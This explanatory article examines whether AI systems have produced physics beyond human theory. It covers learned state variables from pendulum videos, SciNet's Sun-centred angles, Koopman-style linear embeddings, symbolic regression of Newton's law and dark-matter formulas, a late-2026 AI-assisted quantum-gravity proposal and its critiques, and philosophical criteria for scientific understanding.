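# Machine-made physics and technical languages that people may not be able to understand

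## What it would mean for a machine's physics to go beyond human theory

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce equations, experiment designs, proofs and codes that specialists find hard to follow, which raises the question of whether they could develop physics or technical languages beyond current human theory. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) describe an AI search that found more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors (instruments that register ripples in spacetime). Each was more sensitive on paper than the human designs, but after half a year of analysis Krenn and his co-workers still could not see why the AI's designs worked.

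Physicists can compute what each of these detectors would do, by hand or with software, using only established physics. People had not thought of these designs and cannot yet explain them, but the designs obey known laws. A claim that AI has gone "beyond human theory" could mean this or something much stronger, so its possible meanings need to be distinguished.

### Four senses of "beyond known physics"

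The most common kind of new result is a new consequence of an accepted theory. A theory's equations have many consequences that nobody has worked out. Superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance, follows from Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, but nobody sees this on first reading the equation. Krenn and Champion use it as an example of a phenomenon hidden in this way. The detector designs are also new consequences of accepted theory. A machine could keep deriving surprising consequences for a century without changing any of the laws.

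A new choice of variables redescribes behaviour that people already know. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) on astronomical data in Earth-centred coordinates. When the researchers separated out the network's internal variables, they found Sun-centred coordinates. Both sets of coordinates give the planets the same places in the sky, but the Sun-centred set makes their motion far simpler to state. Krenn and colleagues are wary of reading much into rediscoveries like this, because researchers who know the answer may unintentionally build it into the data or the program.

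Some systems predict accurately without offering a law. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which won two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Krenn and colleagues called it an oracle. It predicted the shapes but did not directly give biochemists a principle they could apply to other problems.

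The last possibility is a new physical principle, a claim about nature that existing theory does not contain. Einstein started from the constancy of the speed of light to rethink time and space, and Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* cites this as the precedent scientists have in mind when they ask what AI might do. Such a principle needs evidence from outside the theory. General relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, explained a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds a century, but astronomers had known of the drift for decades. Physicists also wanted a new prediction, as Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) recounts, and the theory predicted that starlight passing the Sun would bend by twice the Newtonian amount. Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues checked this during the 1919 eclipse.

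These categories can overlap. A predictor might be relying on a law that nobody has yet extracted from it. Better variables can also make it possible for people to find a law. For example, Kepler's planets move in ellipses around the Sun, but their paths are not ellipses in Earth-centred coordinates.

### Languages and theories

A formalism is a system of symbols and rules in which physicists state a theory and make calculations. A new theory changes what physicists claim about the world, while a new formalism changes what is easy to express, as a new programming language does. Two general-purpose programming languages can express the same calculations and differ mainly in which ones take little code.

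Programs from Krenn's group had been finding quantum-optics experiments that took people weeks to understand. In 2021 the group introduced Theseus, an algorithm that represents each experiment as a graph (a set of points joined by lines) and prunes the graph to its essentials. Krenn and Champion report that people can usually understand the results at once. In one case they saw why a solution for qubits (two-level quantum systems) worked and extended it to systems with more levels. Ordinary quantum theory already covers all the experiments these graphs represent.

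A change of language can sit very close to a change of theory. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, works with a rewritten general relativity. The familiar version uses a metric, which fixes the distance and time between neighbouring points. The rewritten one uses a tetrad *e*, which sets up a local frame of reference at each point, and a connection *ω*, which fixes how to carry a frame from one point to the next. The curvature of *ω* couples to a further field, *B*. If *B* may vary freely, the equations describe a spacetime in which nothing propagates, so there are no gravitational waves. Now impose the constraint

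*B* = ⋆(*e* ∧ *e*)

where ∧ and ⋆ are standard operations on such fields. Einstein's equations come back, and with them the two independent ways in which gravity can ripple. Going from the metric to the tetrad changes the language. Dropping the constraint changes the theory, though the symbols on the page look nearly the same.

If two AI systems exchange messages that no person can read, the messages might still translate into something ordinary, so their strangeness alone is not evidence of new physics. A new principle also doesn't need a strange notation. The constancy of the speed of light, which overturned the Newtonian account of time, can be stated in one short English sentence.

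### Legible results, interpretable models, verified answers

"I don't understand what the AI did" can mean at least two things. Interpretability is how far people can work out what a model has learned and how it reaches its outputs. Legibility is how far they can follow the output itself, regardless of what they know about the model. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* draws the same distinction and focuses on the concern that AI-made findings might use concepts that do not map onto human ones, or come in a form that suits other AI systems better than human readers.

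People can understand a machine's result without understanding how the machine reached it, or the reverse. A biochemist can read and use a protein structure from AlphaFold with little idea of how the network produced it. A search program may be short enough to inspect line by line and still return a design that nobody can make sense of. Better tools for looking inside neural networks would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

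Verifying a result means establishing that it is correct, which may or may not involve understanding why. For example, millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over some 70 years, but its mechanism is still not fully clear, according to Asimov Press. People can also understand a phenomenon through a theory that isn't true, as they do when they explain the tides with Newton's theory of gravity, which is strictly false. *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a 2017 book by the philosopher Henk de Regt, ties understanding to an ability, and *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024) infers from this that a theory's truth is not what produces understanding.

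In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can now check every step of a proof written in its own formal language. This check can confirm that the formal statement has been proved, but not that the statement captures what its author meant or describes anything in nature.

Physics has no equivalent check, because measurement has to settle the last question. Physicists therefore ask less of an opaque model. David Sutherland, a University of Glasgow theorist interviewed in Malone's *AI's black box problem*, cares more about whether others can reproduce a model's output than about whether they can interpret all its internal features. Whether reproducibility is enough for trust is disputed. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) warns that a scientific community could accumulate impressive knowledge while slowly losing the ability to challenge it.

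### De Regt and Dieks's criterion

All this depends on what "understanding" means, and philosophers of science long preferred to avoid the word. Carl Hempel, who shaped the modern theory of scientific explanation, considered understanding a psychological by-product of research and outside the scope of philosophy. Physicists had their own standards. Lord Kelvin asked whether one could build a mechanical model of a phenomenon, and Erwin Schrödinger wanted to be able to visualise it.

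In 2005 de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a criterion that treats models and pictures as tools for understanding and looks for understanding itself in what scientists can do. It has two parts, which Krenn and colleagues set out and which come to this:

- Scientists can understand a phenomenon *P* if there is an intelligible theory *T* of *P*.
- A theory *T* is intelligible for scientists in context *C* if they can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations.

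Someone who grasps the kinetic theory, which describes a gas as many moving molecules, can tell without calculating that heating a gas in a sealed container will raise its pressure. The molecules move faster, so they strike the walls harder and more often. Someone who can only put the temperature into a formula and read off the pressure has the right answer but, on this criterion, has not yet shown any understanding.

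The gravitational-wave detectors do not quite fit the two-part definition, which classes a whole theory as either intelligible or not. Physicists find the underlying theory as intelligible as any they have, but they cannot see why these particular arrangements work. It seems that a theory can be mostly intelligible but opaque in places.

De Regt holds that intelligibility is not an intrinsic property of a theory, and *Technological Understanding* (2025) notes that his account lets the standard vary from one scientific community to another. "Beyond human understanding" is therefore incomplete unless one says which humans, with what training. His later wording in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* refers to a theory "in one or more of its representations", so a new notation can make a theory intelligible without changing what it claims. Theseus did roughly this for a class of experiments.

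The criterion concerns an ability that shows in performance and doesn't mention human minds or the feeling of insight, which is why Krenn and colleagues could extend it to machines. In their version, a machine has gained scientific understanding if it can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context. The condition "without exact computation" is difficult to apply directly, as Krenn and Champion concede, because computation is all a computer does.

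Krenn and colleagues therefore added a teaching test. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then examines both separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations across a range of contexts, the teacher understood the theory. Krenn and Champion admit that the test is slow and does not scale. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues believed that a machine that truly understood something should always be able to explain it to a person. By 2026 Krenn and Champion thought it uncertain whether people would ever fully understand a superhuman system's solutions, because limited memory and speed push people towards simplified models that such a system might not need. Passing the test would be good evidence of understanding, but failing it would not show that a machine lacked understanding, because its physics might be too hard for any student.

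### The position in December 2026

By the start of December 2026, AI systems had produced many new consequences of accepted theories, found unfamiliar variables that describe known behaviour, and made accurate predictions without a stated law. They had not produced a new physical principle that experiments had confirmed.

The evidence on consequences is the strongest. Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. An AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined also concerns consequences, since physicists had relied on the theory for decades. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) describes the proof as shoring up what they already took for granted. There is less evidence on variables,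 and it comes mainly from networks that learned from video to describe simple moving systems by quantities that physicists could not name.

As for new principles, Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), dated 4 December, found no major physics discovery led by AI. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, experimenters have been searching with algorithms that learn what ordinary collisions look like and flag unusual ones, without a theory that predicts what kind of anomaly to expect. Malone reports that these searches have found no new particles.

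The nearest candidate is Chandrasekaran's paper of 25 November, which proposes a quantum theory of gravity. Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI and Stanford, worked on it with GPT-6 Astra for months. He starts from general relativity, solves its constraints on the surfaces that light traces out from a point, and turns the remaining classical quantities into quantum operators. As a check, he computes an amplitude for creating and annihilating a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical quanta of gravity, and gets a finite result where the usual step-by-step expansion gives infinity. He also recovers the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole.

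Even a proposal that starts from accepted ingredients would count as new physics if it worked, because general relativity does not dictate its own quantum version. The order in which one multiplies quantities matters in quantum theory and makes no difference in classical theory, so a single classical theory can lead to several inequivalent quantum ones. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, makes this point and concludes that the paper does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. Oppenheim, who works on a rival approach, thinks the classical part looks sound. His objections are to what follows:

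- The entropy calculation does not count microscopic states, and it depends on a claim whose proof assumes what it sets out to show.
- The paper takes the central symmetry of general relativity as an axiom, without showing that any theory satisfies its axioms.
- The argument that ordinary gravity re-emerges at large scales relies on an operator that the paper never constructs.

Oppenheim also had a group of AI referees, running on Anthropic's Claude, list the known obstacles to this kind of theory. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. He had not checked every detail of their work. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* collected other first reactions. Among them, the mathematician Peter Woit called the paper a publicity stunt, while the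 physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was struck that a few months with an AI model could now yield what used to take years of work.

These are early verdicts on a paper less than two weeks old, and some of the gaps may close. Even then, it would be unclear how much of the physics to credit to the machine. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that, by Chandrasekaran's own account, the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether an answer matters, while AI agents develop calculations, try alternatives and review arguments. Testing the theory is a harder problem. Huxiu notes that any machine able to observe the quantum effects of gravity lies far beyond present technology, so even if an AI system wrote down the correct theory, physicists would have no measurement to distinguish it from the others.

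## State variables learned from video that physicists could not name

To predict how a pendulum will swing, a physicist needs two numbers, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. These are its state variables, the smallest set of quantities that determines how the system will evolve. A double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first, has four. Most programs that search data for physical laws start with variables that a person has chosen.

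*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Columbia University program that learned state variables from raw video, with no information about angles, arms or gravity. *Nature Computational Science* published the study in July 2022. For the double pendulum, the program produced four variables that predicted the motion well, but the researchers could identify only two of them, and those only loosely.

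### How the program worked

The double pendulum was a real one, with arms about 20 and 18 centimetres long. The researchers filmed it 100 times with a phone, kept 11 seconds of each video and shrank every frame to 128 by 128 pixels. The program took in two consecutive frames at a time, because a single frame shows where the arms are but not how fast they are moving. With three colour values per pixel, each pair of frames contains 98,304 numbers.

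A neural network compressed these numbers into a shorter list (8,192 numbers in one version, 64 in another) and used the list to predict what the camera would record next. Everything in the prediction has to pass through the list, so training pushes the network to keep whatever matters for the motion. In the predicted frames, the angles of the two arms were off by about 0.9 and 1.6 degrees on average, compared with 2.4 and 3.1 degrees for a simple linear extrapolation.

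Even 64 numbers are far more than a double pendulum needs. Each moment of video is now a point in a 64-dimensional space, but the points do not fill that space. If four quantities fix the state, the points lie on a curved four-dimensional sheet. An algorithm by Levina and Bickel estimates the dimension of such a sheet from the distances between neighbouring points. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbours if the points lie along a line, four times as many on a surface and sixteen times as many on a four-dimensional sheet. If *T*ⱼ is the distance from a point to its *j*-th nearest neighbour, and the algorithm looks at *k* neighbours, the estimate at that point is

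*d* = [ (1/(*k* − 1)) Σ ln(*T*ₖ/*T*ⱼ) ]⁻¹, summed over *j* = 1, …, *k* − 1

The program averages this over many points, so the answer is rarely a whole number.

Finally, a smaller network compressed the list again, to only as many numbers as are needed to describe the system, and learned to rebuild the list from them. The researchers called these numbers neural state variables. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (Zhang and Lipson, 2024) explains that one compression is not enough because the pictures deteriorate before a single network's list gets that short.

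### How many variables

The table compares the original estimates with two later ones from Zhang and Lipson, who reran the original method and also tried their own version, which favours smooth variables. The original figures for the last three systems, where nobody knows the right answer, come from Columbia Engineering's announcement (2022).

| System | Known number | Chen and colleagues | Original method, re-run by Zhang and Lipson | Smooth version by Zhang and Lipson |
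|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | 2 | 2.19 | 2.10 | 2.13 |
| Reaction–diffusion wave | 2 | 2.16 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Swing stick (a desk toy) | 4 | 4.89 | 3.86 | 4.26 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Air dancer (a fan-blown figure) | unknown | 8 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 8 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
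| Fireplace flames | unknown | 24 | 10.39 | 8.01 |

Hod Lipson, who directed the Columbia laboratory, considered the program's estimate of 4.7 variables for the double pendulum close enough to 4. The estimate is impressive for a program that had only pixels, but it rounds to 5. Other standard estimators gave between 3.33 and 5.00 on the same data. The program's estimate for the elastic pendulum, 5.34, also rounds to 5, but the researchers gave its compression network six variables, the textbook number. They had no textbook number to use for the flames.

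Columbia Engineering reported that the number of variables stayed the same each time the researchers restarted the program. But in Zhang and Lipson's set-up, the number for the flames fell from 24 to 10 or 8. The flame footage also came from YouTube and was shrunk to the same small frames as the other videos. It seems safer to read 24 as a rough measure of how complicated that video is than as a property of fire.

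### What the researchers could match

For the double pendulum, two of the four variables loosely followed the angles of the arms. Boyuan Chen, the lead author, told Columbia Engineering that the team had tried to correlate the other two with angular and linear velocities, kinetic and potential energy, and combinations of known quantities, but nothing matched well. When the team restarted the program, it produced a different set of variables.

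Chen and colleagues tested how well they could calculate the textbook quantities for the elastic double pendulum from all six learned variables together. They recovered the two angles to within about 8 and 14 degrees, compared with errors of 14 and 28 degrees using six variables from a standard linear compression of the 64-number list. So the learned variables held much of the same information as the textbook quantities, but in mixtures that did not match them one to one.

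Kramer, in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary in the same journal, pointed out that the variables also have no units. Units such as metres per second give a physicist a clue to what an unfamiliar quantity is. An expert still had to supply the meaning of these variables.

### Why the variables need not be readable

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose *x* is a list of state variables that obey *x*′ = *f*(*x*), where the prime means the rate of change in time. Take any smooth function *φ* with a smooth inverse, and describe the system by *y* = *φ*(*x*) instead. By the chain rule,

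*y*′ = *Dφ*(*x*) *f*(*x*), with *x* = *φ*⁻¹(*y*)

where *Dφ* is the matrix of *φ*'s partial derivatives. Every motion in *x* corresponds to exactly one motion in *y*, so both descriptions make the same predictions about anything a camera could record. There are infinitely many such functions, and training that rewards only accurate prediction does not favour the textbook choice.

The simplest oscillator, a mass on a spring, shows how much this can hide. In suitable units its position *q* and momentum *p* obey

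*q*′ = *p*, *p*′ = −*q*

and its energy, ½(*q*² + *p*²), stays constant. On a graph of *p* against *q* the motion is a circle, and circles of every size take the same time to complete. Now put *u* = *q* + *p*³ and *v* = *p*. Nothing is lost, because *q* = *u* − *v*³ and *p* = *v* recover the old variables. The new equations are

*u*′ = *q*′ + 3*p*²*p*′ = *v* − 3*uv*² + 3*v*⁵
*v*′ = −*u* + *v*³

and the conserved energy is now ½[(*u* − *v*³)² + *v*²].

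These equations describe the same spring, so large and small swings still take the same time. But a physicist who saw only the equations for *u* and *v* would probably guess from the fifth power that the times differ. By de Regt and Dieks's criterion, the first pair of equations is about as intelligible as physics gets, and the second pair is hardly intelligible. Matching *u* against known quantities one at a time would also fail, because it is not the position, the momentum or the energy. Chen's team had the same problem with four variables, and they had no formula connecting those variables to the old ones.

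Some facts stay the same after the change. There are still two variables. Close to rest, the higher powers become negligible and the equations reduce to *u*′ = *v* and *v*′ = −*u*, so a reader can find the correct frequency of small oscillations without knowing what *u* is.

The number of variables is meaningful only if the mapping from them back to the observations is smooth. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, note that without smoothness a single variable would always be enough, since one real number can store unlimited information. For example, one number could hold both *q* and *p* by interleaving their decimal digits.

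The original Columbia variables were less smooth than *u* and *v*. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, and Zhang and Lipson both found that the original variables jump abruptly between neighbouring frames, so both follow-up studies penalised large jumps during training. Both studies share authors with the original.

The results were much easier to work with. Zhang and Lipson used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits data, and found that one of their variables for the single pendulum was close to

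*z*₀ = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(*θ* + 1.48)) sin(2*θ* − 0.9) − 0.74 sin *θ* − 0.26

where *θ* is the ordinary angle. No similar formula fitted the original variables. This is still a translation into a quantity people already had, and the search needed measurements of *θ* to find it. For the flames there is no known quantity to translate into.

Huang and colleagues looked instead for properties that stay the same under a change of variables. They trained another network to give the rate of change at every point, solved for the points where it is zero, and decoded these back into pictures. For the single and double pendulums, the pictures showed the arms hanging straight down. The estimated frequency of small swings of the single pendulum was 5.16, against a true value of 5.43. The estimate for a mass on a spring was less accurate, at 10.6 against 8.9. Physicists could use this approach on an unfamiliar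 system without naming its variables, though Huang and colleagues treat the results as starting points that still need checking.

### SciNet and the Sun-centred angles

Iten and colleagues at ETH Zürich built SciNet, the network that switched from Earth-centred to Sun-centred coordinates, and published the journal version of their paper in 2020. Their result looks like the opposite of Columbia's, because astronomers already knew the variables. Most of the difference comes from a rule the ETH researchers imposed.

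SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth at one moment, and had to predict both directions week by week. The data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations spanning Copernicus's lifetime, with Earth and Mars on circular orbits. The network compressed the starting directions into two numbers. To move a week ahead, it could only add a constant to each number. A decoder then turned the numbers back into directions in Earth's sky. According to *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019), the error was below 0.4%.

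Earth-centred angles cannot follow that rule, because Mars sometimes appears to move backwards against the stars. On circular orbits, the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun do follow it, since each grows by a fixed amount every week. Any mixture of the two, such as twice Earth's angle plus three times Mars's, also follows it. SciNet stored such mixtures, and people who already knew the Sun-centred angles could recognise them. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeats the experiment with a later method and again finds mixtures.

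The rule therefore accounts for much of why the network arrived at Copernicus's Sun-centred angles. Real orbits are ellipses, on which a planet speeds up as it nears the Sun, so its true angle does not grow evenly. With realistic orbits, the same rule would favour something like the mean anomaly, an angle astronomers use that grows evenly but does not give the planet's actual direction from the Sun. Iten and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the standard for a good representation "a choice we have to make".

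### The Duke group's linear variables

Chen moved to Duke University in 2022, where his group has pursued a stricter kind of simplicity. In *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings*, Moore, Mann and Chen (2024) look for variables whose equations are linear, with no squares, products or other nonlinear terms. Mathematicians can solve such equations completely with standard methods.

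The idea goes back to the mathematician Bernard Koopman in 1931. Take the nonlinear system *x*′ = −*x*, *y*′ = −*y* + *x*². Add a third variable, *z* = *x*². Then *z*′ = 2*xx*′ = −2*z*, and the system becomes

*x*′ = −*x*, *y*′ = −*y* + *z*, *z*′ = −2*z*

which is linear, at the price of one more variable. Usually the process does not stop so neatly. Each added variable calls for another, and Koopman's general result needs infinitely many. Brunton, Budišić and colleagues (2021), in *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems*, describe finding a finite set that comes close as a central open challenge.

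The Duke method starts from measured time series instead of video. A network compresses a short stretch of past measurements into variables that must evolve linearly. During training, the researchers gradually extend the predictions further ahead. They repeat the training with different numbers of variables and keep the smallest number that does not noticeably worsen the predictions.

| System | Usual state variables | Moore and colleagues | Earlier linear models |
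|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 3 | – |
| Van der Pol oscillator (an electrical circuit) | 2 | 3 | 20 to 100 |
| Duffing oscillator (a particle with two resting places) | 2 | 6 | 21 to 1,000 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell | 4 | 3 | – |
| Lorenz-96 weather model, periodic case | 40 | 14 | – |

Two systems with magnets, one of them a real pendulum, also needed six variables, and a system with several nested cycles needed three. Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *AI Learns to Build Simple Equations for Complex Systems* (2025), which marked the journal publication, says the models were often more than ten times smaller than linear models from earlier machine-learning methods. The pendulum and both oscillators need more variables than in a textbook because their models have to be linear. The nerve-cell and weather models are smaller than the usual descriptions.

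A physicist can tell what a linear variable does without having a formula for it, because each component of a linear system's motion can only oscillate, grow, decay or stay constant. The Columbia variables lacked this advantage. The Duffing model had one nearly constant component, whose value showed which of the two resting places the particle would end up in. For the nerve cell, the method produced a function that shrinks as the cell settles into its regular firing cycle, though nobody has derived a formula for that function.

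The method did worst on the double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. Tiny differences in the starting position grow quickly, and a finite linear model cannot fully reproduce that. Moore and colleagues still obtained usable forecasts, but adding more variables barely changed the error, so the method could not show how many variables the system needs.

### New coordinates or new physics

All these methods are designed to find simple variables, but their definitions of simplicity differ. The Duffing oscillator needs two variables if simplicity means the fewest variables, and six if it means linear equations. Defining simplicity as smoothness works better for a swinging arm than for colliding balls, whose velocities change almost instantly. No physical fact determines which definition is right, and each suits some systems better than others.

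Iten and colleagues suggest that existing theories may not be the simplest account of the data, only the ones that followed most naturally from earlier theories. If so, a program that ignores human habits might do better. Zhang and Lipson instead push the variables towards the kind people already use, which makes them easier to read but probably makes the program less likely to find a truly foreign description.

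For the pendulums, whose equations are known, the program in the 2022 study found new coordinates for known physics, like *u* and *v* for the spring. For the flames and the lava lamp, it found a compact way to predict a video, and nobody has shown that this conflicts with ordinary fluid mechanics or adds to it. Columbia Engineering announced the study under the heading "Alternative Physics", and Lipson wondered whether intelligent aliens would have found the same laws as people, but the evidence supports a more modest claim. Sam Moore says the Duke method "is not about replacing physics".

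New coordinates can still lead people to a law, as Sun-centred ones did for Kepler. Lipson gives the example of acceleration, which people had to define precisely before Newton could state his law of motion. Acceleration was useful because it applied to both cannonballs and planets, whereas the Columbia variables change whenever the program restarts and describe one apparatus filmed by one camera. To become part of a new theory, a learned variable would have to keep its meaning across systems and appear in a law that predicts something not yet observed.

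## Equations found in data, and an orbit predictor that had not learned gravity

Once researchers have chosen their variables, a program can search for an equation that connects them. The usual method is symbolic regression, which Zhang and Lipson used on their pendulum. Its output is a line of algebra, so a physicist can read it, check its units and try it on new cases. Researchers also run such searches on trained neural networks, hoping that a network that predicts well has learned a law they can extract. Several teams have succeeded, but in 2025 researchers at Harvard and MIT described a network that did not seem to have learned Newton's law of gravity, even though it predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly.

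### How a program searches for a formula

The researcher first lists what a formula may contain, which includes the measured quantities, adjustable constants, and operations such as addition or cosine. Each formula can be drawn as a tree, with operations at the branching points and quantities or constants at the tips. The number of candidates grows very fast with length, since *M* symbols can form *M*ᴸ strings of length *L* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*). Ten symbols and a length of 13 give ten trillion strings, though most of them are not valid formulas.

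No program can try them all, so many imitate natural selection:

1. The program generates a population of random formulas, adjusts the constants in each to fit the data, and measures the remaining error.
2. It copies the better formulas with random changes. A mutation might turn a plus sign into a multiplication sign or replace a whole branch of the tree. Two formulas can also swap branches.
3. It discards the worse formulas and repeats the cycle, often until it has tried millions.
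4. It reports the best formula it found at each length.

*Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) describes two other approaches. Some programs only fit the coefficients of a fixed list of terms. AI Feynman uses a neural network to find symmetries that split one hard search into several easier ones.

If only the error counted, the program would keep lengthening its formulas until they fitted the noise in the data. A simple remedy is to charge for length:

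score = error + *α* × complexity

Complexity is the number of symbols, *α* is the penalty for each symbol, and the equation with the lowest score is best. Suppose someone drops a ball and measures total falls of 5.0, 19.4, 44.3 and 78.3 metres after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. With *α* = 0.05, three candidate equations compare as follows.

| Formula for the distance | Symbols | Average error (metres) | Score |
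|---|---|---|---|
| 14.8 × *t* | 3 | 9.80 | 9.95 |
| 4.9 × *t* × *t* | 5 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 4.9 × *t* × *t* − 0.15 × cos(3.14 × *t*) | 12 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The longest formula fits 10 centimetres better on average because its cosine follows the measurement errors. It still scores worse than the ordinary law of falling bodies, because its seven extra symbols add a penalty of 0.35. But if the penalty per symbol, *α*, were 0.01, the cosine formula would score better by 0.17 to 0.20.

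Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, avoid setting a price. They take the best formula at each length and choose the one that brings the steepest drop in error for the length it adds:

−Δ ln(error) / Δ(complexity)

For the ball, the step from the first formula to the second scores about 2.1, and the step from the second to the third about 0.16. Both rules favour short formulas, and that preference comes from the researcher, not from the data.

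### Newton's law from 31 bodies

A direct search for a law becomes infeasible when many objects act on one another. Cranmer and colleagues give the example of a law that combines two unknown functions, each with a billion candidate formulas. A program searching for both at once must consider 10¹⁸ combinations. If a neural network first learns the two functions separately, the program can run two searches of a billion each.

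Lemos and colleagues did this for the solar system. Their data gave the positions and velocities of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons every half hour from 1980 to 2013. The network calculated a force for each pair of bodies, added up the forces on each body, and divided each total by an adjustable number that represented that body's mass. After training on the first 30 years, it predicted accelerations in the last three with an error of about 0.2%, though its simulated orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months.

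The team then ran PySR, an open-source symbolic regression program, on 500 examples of the learned force. It tested more than a hundred million formulas, and the highest score went to

**F** = −*G* *M*₁*M*₂ **r** / *r*³

This is Newton's law. The vector **r** cancels one power of *r*, so the force falls with the square of the distance. The formula had a complexity of 13. Another formula, with a complexity of 17, gave orbits that overlapped perfectly with Newton's but was not selected because it was longer.

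The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. When the researchers replaced the learned force with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

The result is best read as a test of the method on a law that was already known, and the team supplied much of the physics. They built in Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and his third (forces between two bodies are equal and opposite), and they assumed that no place or direction in space is special. The data also came from NASA's Horizons service, which computes orbits from gravitational models fitted to observations, so the numbers already depended on a theory of gravity.

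### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues had already tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter, which makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, gathers in clumps called halos. The researchers took a computer simulation with 215,854 halos and looked for a formula that predicts how far the density of matter at a halo exceeds the average, using the masses and positions of the halo and its neighbours. They trained a network and then searched it with Eureqa, an earlier program by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson. For halo *i*, the excess density came out as

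*δ*ᵢ = *C*₁ + *e*ᵢ / (*C*₂ + *C*₃*M*ᵢ)

*e*ᵢ = Σ (*C*₄ + *M*ⱼ) / (*C*₅ + (*C*₆*r*ᵢⱼ)^*C*₇), summed over the neighbours *j*

where *M* is mass, *r*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the *C*s are fitted constants. The sum gives heavy neighbours more weight and distant ones less. The average error was 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand, which adds up the mass within a fixed radius. Some of the gain may come from flexibility, since the new formula has seven adjustable constants and the old one has three.

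A second test is more persuasive. The researchers withheld the densest fifth of the halos, repeated the whole procedure, and obtained a formula of the same form. The formula was slightly less accurate than the network on the remaining halos, with an average error of 0.081 against 0.063, but much more accurate on the withheld ones, with 0.089 against 0.142.

Cranmer and colleagues called this formula a new law for dark matter. Its form was new, and they could not yet explain all the ways it differed from the older formula. But it summarises a consequence of known physics, because gravity moves everything in the simulation.

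### Forces between dust grains

A study of dusty plasma has a better claim to have found something new about nature, because it used laboratory measurements and contradicted common assumptions. A plasma is a gas of charged particles, and a dusty plasma also contains small charged grains. *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023) describes tracking between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, moving through an argon plasma. *PNAS* published the work in 2025 and later gave it a Cozzarelli Prize, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026).

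Ions stream past each grain and leave a wake that acts on the other grains, so a leading grain attracts the one behind it, while the trailing grain repels the leader. These forces are not equal and opposite because the flowing plasma also exchanges momentum with the grains. The network that Lemos and colleagues used on the solar system could not have represented such forces, because they had built Newton's third law into it.

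The Emory team used three networks, one each for the forces between grains, the forces from the surroundings, and drag. Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025) reports that the team needed more than a year of weekly meetings to find the right structure. Together the networks explained more than 99% of the variation in the grains' horizontal accelerations in data not used to train them.

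No program searched for a formula in this case. The researchers fitted the learned forces to one that plasma physicists already used:

*F* = (*A*/*ρ*)(1/*ρ* + 1/*λ*) e^(−*ρ*/*λ*)

Here *ρ* is the distance between two grains, *A* depends on their charges, and *λ* is the screening length, which sets how far the force reaches before the plasma hides it. Two results were unexpected:

- Physicists usually assume that *λ* depends only on the plasma. In the fits it grew with the size of the grains and varied almost threefold between pairs.
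- The simplest theory makes a grain's charge proportional to its radius. Mass goes as the cube of the radius, so charge should go as mass to the power 1/3. The fitted powers ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with the gas pressure.

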